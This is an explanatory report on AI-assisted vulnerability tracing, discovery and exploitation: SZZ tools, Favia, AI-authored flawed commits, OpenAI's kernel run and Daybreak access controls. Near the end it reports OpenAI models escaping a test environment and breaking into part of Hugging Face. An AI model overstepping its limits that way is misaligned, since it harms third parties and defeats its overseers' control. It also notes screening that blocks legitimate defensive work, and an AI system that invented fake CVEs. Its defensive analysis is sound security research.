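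Qi and colleagues compared the start of the version range in recent NVD records with their hand labels. The records began too early in 85% of cases, by as much as 9,765 days, or almost 27 years. Qi and colleagues think the NVD's analysts are being cautious. The analysts can usually learn from a CVE description and its fix which version repaired the flaw, but not which one introduced it. Without knowing the introducing commit, they can be sure of including every vulnerable version only by marking all versions before the fix. For the photo viewer, such a record would list "all versions before release 4", which includes every vulnerable version but also falsely marks release 1.

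The 85% figure covers only recent flaws in C and C++ code for which D-SZZ had found the labelled commit, not the whole database. The choice of definition cannot explain the result, because a definition that picked a later commit than the labels do would make the records look even less accurate.

Qi and colleagues reported 16 wrong records to the NVD, for projects including the Linux kernel, the image program ImageMagick and the communications library PJSIP. The NVD confirmed all 16 and corrected the ranges of affected versions. This is good evidence that hand-checked traces can improve the database, but it doesn't measure how often D-SZZ is right, because the researchers chose which cases to submit.

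They did not report every discrepancy because the NVD asks for detailed public evidence for each one, such as a thorough analysis of the code. Producing this evidence takes far longer than finding the suspicious records. D-SZZ processed 5,993 fixes from 424 projects in 23.7 hours, about 14 seconds each. The same audit with a language model would cost more, because LLMBisect used about 727,000 tokens per fix in their tests and LLM4SZZ used about 70,000.

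Records can also omit vulnerable versions, which is the more dangerous error. *CrossPloit* (2026) examined 45 CVEs in Python web applications and confirmed 149 earlier vulnerable versions outside the listed ranges. This count covers only the versions examined, so it doesn't show how common such omissions are. But it shows that users cannot assume a published range includes every vulnerable version.

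Some records describe flaws that do not exist. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security company JFrog checked 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository. An AI system had invented 54 of them, yet they had reached the NVD. No commit introduced these flaws, so a tracing tool should return none. A tool that always returns its best candidate would give an invented flaw a plausible origin and a list of affected versions.

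### Records that maintainers keep themselves

Maintainers can avoid much of this guesswork by recording the introducing commit when they fix a flaw, while they still remember what went wrong. The Linux kernel project has issued its own CVE records since early 2024, which list the introducing commit, when known, and the fix commit on each maintained branch. The advisories of curl, a widely used data transfer program, also link to the commit that introduced each flaw.

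These records are better evidence than a version range that an outside analyst infers, but maintainers also make mistakes, such as the wrong `Fixes:` tags in the kernel. If a tag points to the commit that first added a feature instead of the later one that broke it, any version range based on the tag starts too early. Zhang and colleagues also note that the criteria for kernel CVEs loosened in 2024, so many kernel bugs that have little to do with security now have CVE numbers. A distributor therefore can't tell from an exact version range alone whether a bug is worth patching.

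When a developer leaves out the tag, a language model could suggest a commit, and a maintainer could check that suggestion faster than they could search the history themselves. None of the tests described so far measures whether maintainers who use such a tool keep more accurate records.

### Tracing flaws to AI-written code

Since 2025, the author of an introducing commit has often been an AI coding tool. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* traces published vulnerabilities to the commits that introduced them and counts those in which such a tool wrote the faulty code. Hanqing Zhao, a research assistant at the lab, said in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that nobody had tracked these vulnerabilities before.

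*ai wrote the code the cve is still yours*, a blog post by the security company AppSec Labs, describes the Radar's method. The Radar takes vulnerabilities from public databases and uses git blame to trace each one to its original commit. It then looks for more than 15 signatures of AI tools, such as a bot's email address, a typical commit message or a line that names the tool as co-author. The dashboard lists GPT-5.4, a language model, as the verifier of its recent cases.

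The latest count runs from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026:

| What the Radar counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Advisories scanned | 46,831 |
| Share of advisories with a known fix | 24% |
| Vulnerabilities linked to AI tools | 78 |
| Of these, rated critical or high | 43 |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six cases for January 2026, 15 for February and at least 35 for March. Growing use of AI tools is one likely reason for the increase, but a single project can strongly affect such small numbers. About 20 of the first 74 confirmed cases came from OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant.

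Only about 11,200 of the 46,831 advisories had a fix, which is needed to trace a vulnerability to the commit that introduced it. The 78 vulnerabilities traced to AI tools make up 0.7% of these. Dividing by all 46,831 gives 0.2%, but this treats every vulnerability that could not be traced as if AI tools had not written it. Even 0.7% is not the true share, because both the trace and the search for signatures can fail.

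Tracing errors can raise or lower the count. Suppose a coding agent had made the photo viewer's edit of January 2023. If the trace stopped there, the Radar would attribute the flaw to the agent, although a person had written it four years earlier. If an agent had written the copying line and a person had edited it later, the trace might stop at the person's commit, and the Radar would miss the case. The second error is probably harder to catch, because a reviewer, human or model, can recheck a case the Radar has flagged but has no reason to recheck a commit without an AI signature. Tracing can also miss the right commit altogether, since git blame cannot reach nearly a quarter of the bug-introducing commits in the Linux kernel, as Lyu and colleagues point out.

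Missing authorship marks can only lower the count. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao said that OpenClaw had more than 300 security advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written, but that most traces of the tools were gone. From projects like this one, he estimated that the real number was five to ten times the Radar's count, which would be 370 to 740 cases rather than the 74 confirmed at that point. This is a rough guess, because it depends on projects without marks being similar to the few in which the lab could see what had happened.

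Without identifying signatures, an agent's code is hard to distinguish from a person's. *Agent or Human?* (2026) removed the signatures from commits by five coding agents and compared them with human commits from the same repositories. The commit messages differed most clearly, with a median of 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. A classifier given only the code change had an AUC of 0.716, against 0.5 for guessing. Part of this score came from the size of the changes, because it dropped substantially among commits of similar size. People also revise an agent's code after it enters a project, so an agent and a person may both have written parts of the same faulty line.

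*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) proposes adding a standard line to each commit that states whether an AI tool took part, similar to the "Signed-off-by" line developers already use to confirm that they have the right to contribute their code. The study searched 180 million repositories and found 1,127,201 commits by GitHub Copilot's agent, 850,157 by Claude Code and 209,911 by Google's Jules. The Claude Code total is a minimum, since some commits may carry no detectable mark.

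Such totals are needed, along with a count of CVEs, to tell whether AI tools introduce flaws more often than people do. The census used SZZ for a first comparison, covering bugs of all kinds. AI commits preceded later human bug fixes less often than chance would predict. According to the study, this is because developers mostly give these agents repairs and maintenance work, so the result does not show that an agent would write safer code than a person on the same task. Such a comparison also counts unmarked AI commits as human, which would obscure any real difference between the two groups.

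## The same abilities in attackers' hands, 2025 to 2026

To identify the commit that introduced a flaw, a model has to understand the flaw, and attackers need the same understanding. In 2026, language models also became good at finding unknown flaws and at writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system or take control of it. Defenders also search for unknown flaws, to repair them before attackers find them, and write exploits to learn which flaws are serious.

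### Tracing, finding and exploiting

The three tasks start from different information, and testers check the results in different ways:

| | Tracing a known flaw | Finding an unknown flaw | Exploiting a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | The fix and the project's earlier history | The current code | A known flaw and the program that contains it |
| How testers check the result | They compare it with a label | They reproduce the failure | They run the exploit on an isolated system |
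| Who gains | Distributors and users who need to know which versions to patch | Maintainers if the finder reports the flaw, attackers if the finder keeps it | Defenders who need to know how serious a flaw is, and attackers |

An agent that looks for flaws can test its guesses. If a program crashes on a test input, the flaw is real, and if nothing happens, the agent can try something else. A tracing agent rarely gets such feedback. Its answers are scored against labels, some of which are wrong. The three-version check that Yang and colleagues used can test a tracing agent's answer, but only for flaws with an input that triggers them.

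OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes several tests of the other two abilities. In one, a model receives the current release of an open-source project, looks for flaws, demonstrates how much damage they could do and writes a report. In another, ExploitGym, it has to turn known flaws into working exploits inside a controlled environment. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work, did better on both than GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it is based on. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse on a third test, which also scores the quality of the report, and OpenAI thinks this is because it sometimes wrote shorter reports. On a harder exploitation test, the general model did best under the standard limit on the number of steps. The general model therefore already has much of the ability.

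The tracing studies did not test whether their agents could find or exploit flaws, so their scores are weak evidence of either ability. Knowing the introducing commit also gives an attacker little help, because the fix already shows where the flaw is and the CVE record lists the affected versions, though not always correctly.

### Reading public fixes

The work of attackers and defenders overlaps most in an earlier step, reading the fix. Open-source developers publish each repair in the project's history, often before most users can install it. Sometimes they publish a silent fix, a security repair that they do not announce as one. Attackers are less likely to notice a silent fix, but anyone can still read the diff.

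Suppose the photo viewer's fix of May 2024 had the message "Tidy up title handling". Between the fix and release 4 in June, anyone who compared the old copying line with the new one could have learned that releases 2 and 3 did not check the title's length. A company with its own copy of the code could have repaired it early, but an attacker could also have found the flaw before ordinary users had a safe release to install.

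This happened with the Linux kernel in 2026. According to Techzine's *It's raining Linux vulnerabilities*, the kernel's security team silently fixed a flaw before the mailing list for Linux distributors heard about it, frustrating some of its members. Soon afterwards, the discoverer of another flaw, Dirty Frag, had to publish it early because a third party had worked out what a silent commit repaired. Attackers had already used both flaws when the article appeared. Techzine does not report whether the third party used AI, and saw no major wave of AI-driven exploits at that point. The case shows that outsiders can work out what a silent fix repairs before the planned announcement, but not whether the usual time between a fix and the first attack has become shorter.

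### Favia and the search for a fix

Tools that recognise security fixes are older than today's language models. *Favia* (Storhaug, Sun and Li, 2026) describes early tools that searched commit messages for words such as "fix" and "bug", and later ones that used neural networks trained on the changed code. VulFixMiner, for example, uses a version of CodeBERT trained to detect silent fixes. LLM4VFD uses a language model to match descriptions of vulnerabilities with code changes. CommitShield recognises fixes and also traces the commits that introduced the vulnerabilities.

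Their own tool, Favia, starts from a published CVE and looks for the commit that fixed it. This is useful because many CVE records do not link to the fix, and a distributor needs the fix to repair its own copy of the code. Backward tracing needs it too. Favia works in two stages:

1. A conventional classifier ranks all the commits in the project's history by how likely they are to be the fix, and keeps a small number from the top.
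2. An agent examines each of these commits. It can read the CVE record, a description of that type of weakness and the whole project as it stood just before the commit. It looks for the vulnerable part of the program, follows the code around it and decides whether the change removes the cause of the flaw.

The first stage is necessary because the Linux kernel has more than 1.4 million commits. If an agent examined all of them for one CVE, at one cent each, and wrongly accepted one in 10,000, the search would cost $14,000 and return about 140 wrong commits along with the right one. A shortlist avoids most of that cost and most of those errors, but the agent can't find a fix that the ranking leaves out. PatchFinder, an earlier two-stage tool, had the right fix among its first ten candidates in about 81% of cases.

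An example in the paper shows why the second stage reads more than the diff. CVE-2014-100019 is a flaw in the database library POMM that let attackers run their own database commands. The fix makes one component, PgLTree, treat quotation marks and backslashes in its input as ordinary text. Another commit in the same project also changes how the code handles backslashes, but in a different component. The two diffs look related, so a tool that matches keywords could easily accept both. To reject the wrong one, a reader has to check whether the changed code has anything to do with PgLTree.

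Storhaug and colleagues tested Favia on more than 8 million commits from 3,708 projects. In the realistic test, where every commit in a project was a candidate, Favia had the highest F1 with every model they tried. Its recall reached 0.98, and its precision was up to 92% higher than that of earlier tools based on language models.

They also repeated the test with random commits as the wrong answers, as many earlier studies had. This raised F1 scores by up to 95% and made the tools look more alike. A random commit usually has nothing to do with security, so it is easy to reject. The candidates that remain after ranking are harder to reject because they resemble the fix. Tests of commit-time detection that used only fixes as harmless examples were too easy in a similar way.

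More than 85% of the errors by Favia's agent came from accepting a superficial link between a commit and the CVE, or from misunderstanding the cause of the flaw. Few came from searching too little of the code. Simple-SZZ-Agent, by contrast, missed several introducing commits because they were never among its candidates. Better models may therefore help Favia more directly than they help tools that depend on a narrow list of commits.

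A distributor has to find every fix that matters to its users, so a tool that missed half of them would leave many machines exposed. The same tool might be good enough for an attacker, who needs only one flaw that someone has not patched yet. False alarms also harm defenders more, because installing an unnecessary patch can break something.

Favia starts from a CVE, which limits the harm somewhat because the flaw is already public. A tool that recognises silent fixes without a CVE helps attackers more, because it can reveal that a flaw exists. It also helps distributors more, since nobody has told them they need the fix. The developers who write the fix gain nothing from either kind of tool, because they already know what they repaired.

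### OpenAI's 948 kernel flaws

If a model can find a flaw in the code, an attacker doesn't have to wait for a fix. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported the largest public result of this kind. In one run, an automated system found, confirmed and wrote patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. All of them allowed local privilege escalation, in which someone who already has limited access to a machine takes full control of it, but none by itself lets an outsider in.

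The system reproduced 1,724 flaws in total and produced working exploits for 948 of them, according to Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), quoting the news site Axios, reports that people reviewed the findings before OpenAI sent reports and proposed fixes to the maintainers. The same model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.

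The run cost about $1.2 million at OpenAI's prices. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw. Across all 1,724 flaws, it is about $700 each. Neither figure includes the time people spent reviewing the findings or the time maintainers needed to check the patches.

About a third of the flaws were already under public discussion, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. If this means a third of the 948, about 630 were not, and the cost for each of these was about $1,900. That is still very little for a flaw that gives full control of a Linux machine. In July, Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*, reported security contest prizes of $17,500 to $70,000 for exploits of this type.

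Accounts differ on how many of the flaws maintainers have patched. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*, writes that the software's owners had patched all of them. OpenAI describes maintainers as "moving quickly to patch vulnerabilities", which suggests that some of the work was still under way. Even an accepted patch protects users only after distributors release it and users install it.

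Code history seems to have played little part in the discovery. OpenAI's summary of the run does not mention it, and Leong describes agents that worked through the kernel's source code. The discovery test that OpenAI described in August also gave models the current release of a project. This makes sense, because a flaw is present in the current code regardless of who wrote it or when. History matters after the discovery, when someone has to find out which older versions also have the flaw.

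Tracing is cheap at that stage. Simple-SZZ-Agent cost $0.38 per fix in its default set-up, so tracing 948 fixes would cost about $360, less than a third of what OpenAI spent on finding and exploiting a single flaw. This excludes checking the traces, which may cost more than running the model. Large discovery runs could make some of this checking easier because they produce inputs that trigger the flaws, which most kernel CVEs lack. Maintainers could test older versions with these inputs, though publishing them before users have patched would help attackers.

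### The load on maintainers and distributors

OpenAI's run came on top of a rise in kernel flaws that had begun earlier in the year. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) gives approximate numbers from a graph by Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions:

| Kernel version | CVEs per release |
|---|---|
| 6.9 to 6.19 | About 500 |
| From 7.0 | About 1,000 |
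| 7.2 | More than 1,500 |
| 7.3, projected | Possibly more than 2,000 |

AI tools found most of the flaws in the recent releases. These tools come from other companies as well as OpenAI. TechSpot reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in the kernel and other large open-source projects.

The kernel project's broad criteria for assigning CVEs explain part of the high count, but not why it tripled in 2026. The criteria date from early 2024, before version 6.9, and the count then stayed near 500 for about two years. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, still names them as one cause of the increase in a blog post quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

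The kernel has not necessarily become less safe, because most of the flaws are minor or affect old hardware drivers and features that few people use. Earlier in the year, maintainers got rid of dozens of CVEs by removing a batch of these drivers and the kernel's support for ISDN, an old type of digital telephone line.

But even minor reports take time. The kernel's maintainers went from receiving two or three security reports a week two years ago to five to ten a day in 2026. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, called the private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable".

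The ordinary development lists have a similar problem. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, estimated that AI had driven between a third and a half of the 648 patches for one release. He described these as low-priority fixes, tidying or clarifications. "We are completely overwhelmed," he wrote, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. Some submissions described flaws that did not exist, and a person still has to read each of these before rejecting it.

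OpenAI's reports came with a reproduced failure and a proposed patch, which should make them easier to handle than bare claims. But a maintainer still has to decide whether the patch is right, whether it breaks something else and which older versions need it. Which versions need the patch depends on which commit introduced the vulnerability, so finding more vulnerabilities also means tracing more commits.

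Distributors then have to deliver the fixes. In September 2026, Canonical said it was moving to a two-week release cycle for its kernels. It also aims to make users safer within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's publication by offering a temporary workaround if a safe one exists. If there is none, it will say so and suggest general precautions.

A simple calculation shows why the cycle matters. If developers publish λ fixes a day, and users install them after an average of T days, the average number of public fixes that a user has not installed is

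N = λ × T

The kernel project patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in October 2026, or about 33 a day. If users installed fixes after an average delay of 60 days, about 2,000 public fixes would be missing from a user's machine at any time. With a delay of 14 days, about 460 would be missing. If the number of fixes tripled, users would have to cut the delay to a third to keep the number of missing fixes the same.

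Most of these fixes would not matter to a given user, whose machine may lack the affected hardware or run a version from before the flaw was introduced. Accurate tracing helps in the second case, because a distributor can skip the fixes its version doesn't need and deliver the others sooner.

### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

OpenAI argues that defenders have "a narrowing window" and should get the strongest models before attackers can use AI on a large scale. Defenders have some advantages. They can search their own code before releasing it and fix a flaw for everyone at once, and maintainers know their code better than outsiders do. An attacker who relies on a flaw can no longer use it against users who install the fix.

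How much this helps depends on whether attackers would have found the same flaws. If OpenAI had fixed 948 flaws and attackers were using entirely different ones, users would be no safer. There is some evidence that searches overlap, which makes a fix more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker would have found. A third of the flaws OpenAI found were already under discussion. Mascellino also describes how Lee Jia Jie, an intern at the Singapore security firm STAR Labs, used AI to find a kernel flaw that had existed for two to three years. An AI system called KyleBot independently reported the same flaw two days before the contest for which Lee had prepared his work.

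If two searches can find the same old flaw at about the same time, an attacker can find it too, and maintainers may have only days to respond. Lee, who had never worked on the Linux kernel before, said AI made his search for an unknown flaw so much easier that it was like analyzing a known one. He also found that AI still had blind spots and made reasoning mistakes, and concluded that detailed knowledge of the code remained important.

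People who expect attackers to gain more point to slow patching. A defender has to find the flaw, fix it, publish the fix and get it onto every machine, while an attacker can exploit any machine that hasn't been patched yet. Each public fix also reveals a flaw that some users still have. So when defenders find flaws faster, they also create more N-day vulnerabilities, at least for a while.

Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), planned to say at the launch of its annual report on 3 November that AI was helping people to find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. He also planned to warn of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, because attackers could now find and exploit neglected flaws on a much larger scale. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*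 that, at the time, experts had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discoveries.

Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using AI agents with software originally built for authorised security testing. AI made the attacks faster, larger in scale, more persistent and cheaper. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and that the tools did not let attackers do anything a typical attacker could not do without them.

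The two statements are compatible because the annual report compared discoveries with exploitation in general, while the later warning counted attacks that used AI. Some of these may have replaced attacks that people would have carried out by hand. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) makes a similar distinction, judging that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

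So far, this evidence fits the concern about slow patching better than the fear that attackers will use AI to find many secret flaws. If attackers mostly exploit old weaknesses, new kernel fixes do little to protect an organisation that has not installed last year's patches. An organisation that patches quickly may be safer than before, because it gets all the new fixes. The NCSC's warning was aimed mainly at organisations that neglect basic security, for which AI leaves less room for error.

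This could change. In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in the most capable models alters the risk for all organisations. Attacks seen in the autumn reflect the tools attackers had then, which were probably weaker than the model OpenAI used on the kernel. Attackers who use a secret flaw also try to avoid detection, so their attacks are less likely to appear in early reports.

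### Who may use the strongest models

Model developers try to keep this advantage for defenders by controlling access. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels for approved people and organisations. Daybreak Blue gives them OpenAI's general models with fewer restrictions, for work such as finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, responding to attacks and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research, including writing exploits.

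The restrictions work at two points. A separate system screens requests about security, and the model itself may refuse. OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced work of the kind that attackers could also use:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
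| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the screening, but this made almost no difference here because the model still refused nearly every request. The large change came from training a model to refuse less. These figures measure how often the models comply, not their skill, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as the specialised model on some of the ability tests. Protection therefore depends heavily on the general model's refusals and on keeping the specialised model away from people who would misuse it.

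To get access, users must prove their identity, secure their accounts, state that their work is lawful and accept monitoring. Since September 2026, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that protects an account even if someone steals the password. In November, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the company feared the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if the wrong people got it. Johnson reports that OpenAI added further identity checks, more monitoring and more frequent checks during risky tasks.

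Some of these rules exist because the model itself might attack systems outside an agreed test, even when its user is approved and has good intentions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a large website for sharing AI models and code. OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of that incident. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that looks for exploitable flaws but stays within the limits that researchers set.

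Controls can also discourage the people they are meant to help. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard screening sometimes blocks legitimate defensive work. In the autumn, it told Daybreak Blue users that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Some feared that OpenAI would use their work to build competing products. According to Johnson, the company later said that users could still keep their data out of model training, and that it wanted the data to prevent misuse. Even that use of the data may lead someone investigating a flaw with no fix yet to choose another tool.

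One company's rules also have no effect on models from other developers. The NCSC attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Access limits can still delay the use of the strongest models, which gives maintainers time to find and fix flaws, but they do little about weaknesses that cheaper models can already exploit.

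OpenAI's description of Daybreak does not mention tracing the commits that introduced vulnerabilities. The nearest permitted uses are code review and checking patches, both part of Daybreak Blue. Tracing does not require an exploit or access to anyone else's system, so there is little reason to limit it to approved users. A screening system might still block a tracing request by mistake, since the request may contain a CVE description, vulnerable code and a question about what went wrong. An attacker could ask the same question about the same fix, and the text alone might not reveal the purpose.

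The published tracing tools ran on general commercial or open-weight models, not on models like GPT-6 Cyber. A distributor can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending unpublished flaws to another company or asking for approval. An attacker can also use the same model to read public fixes.
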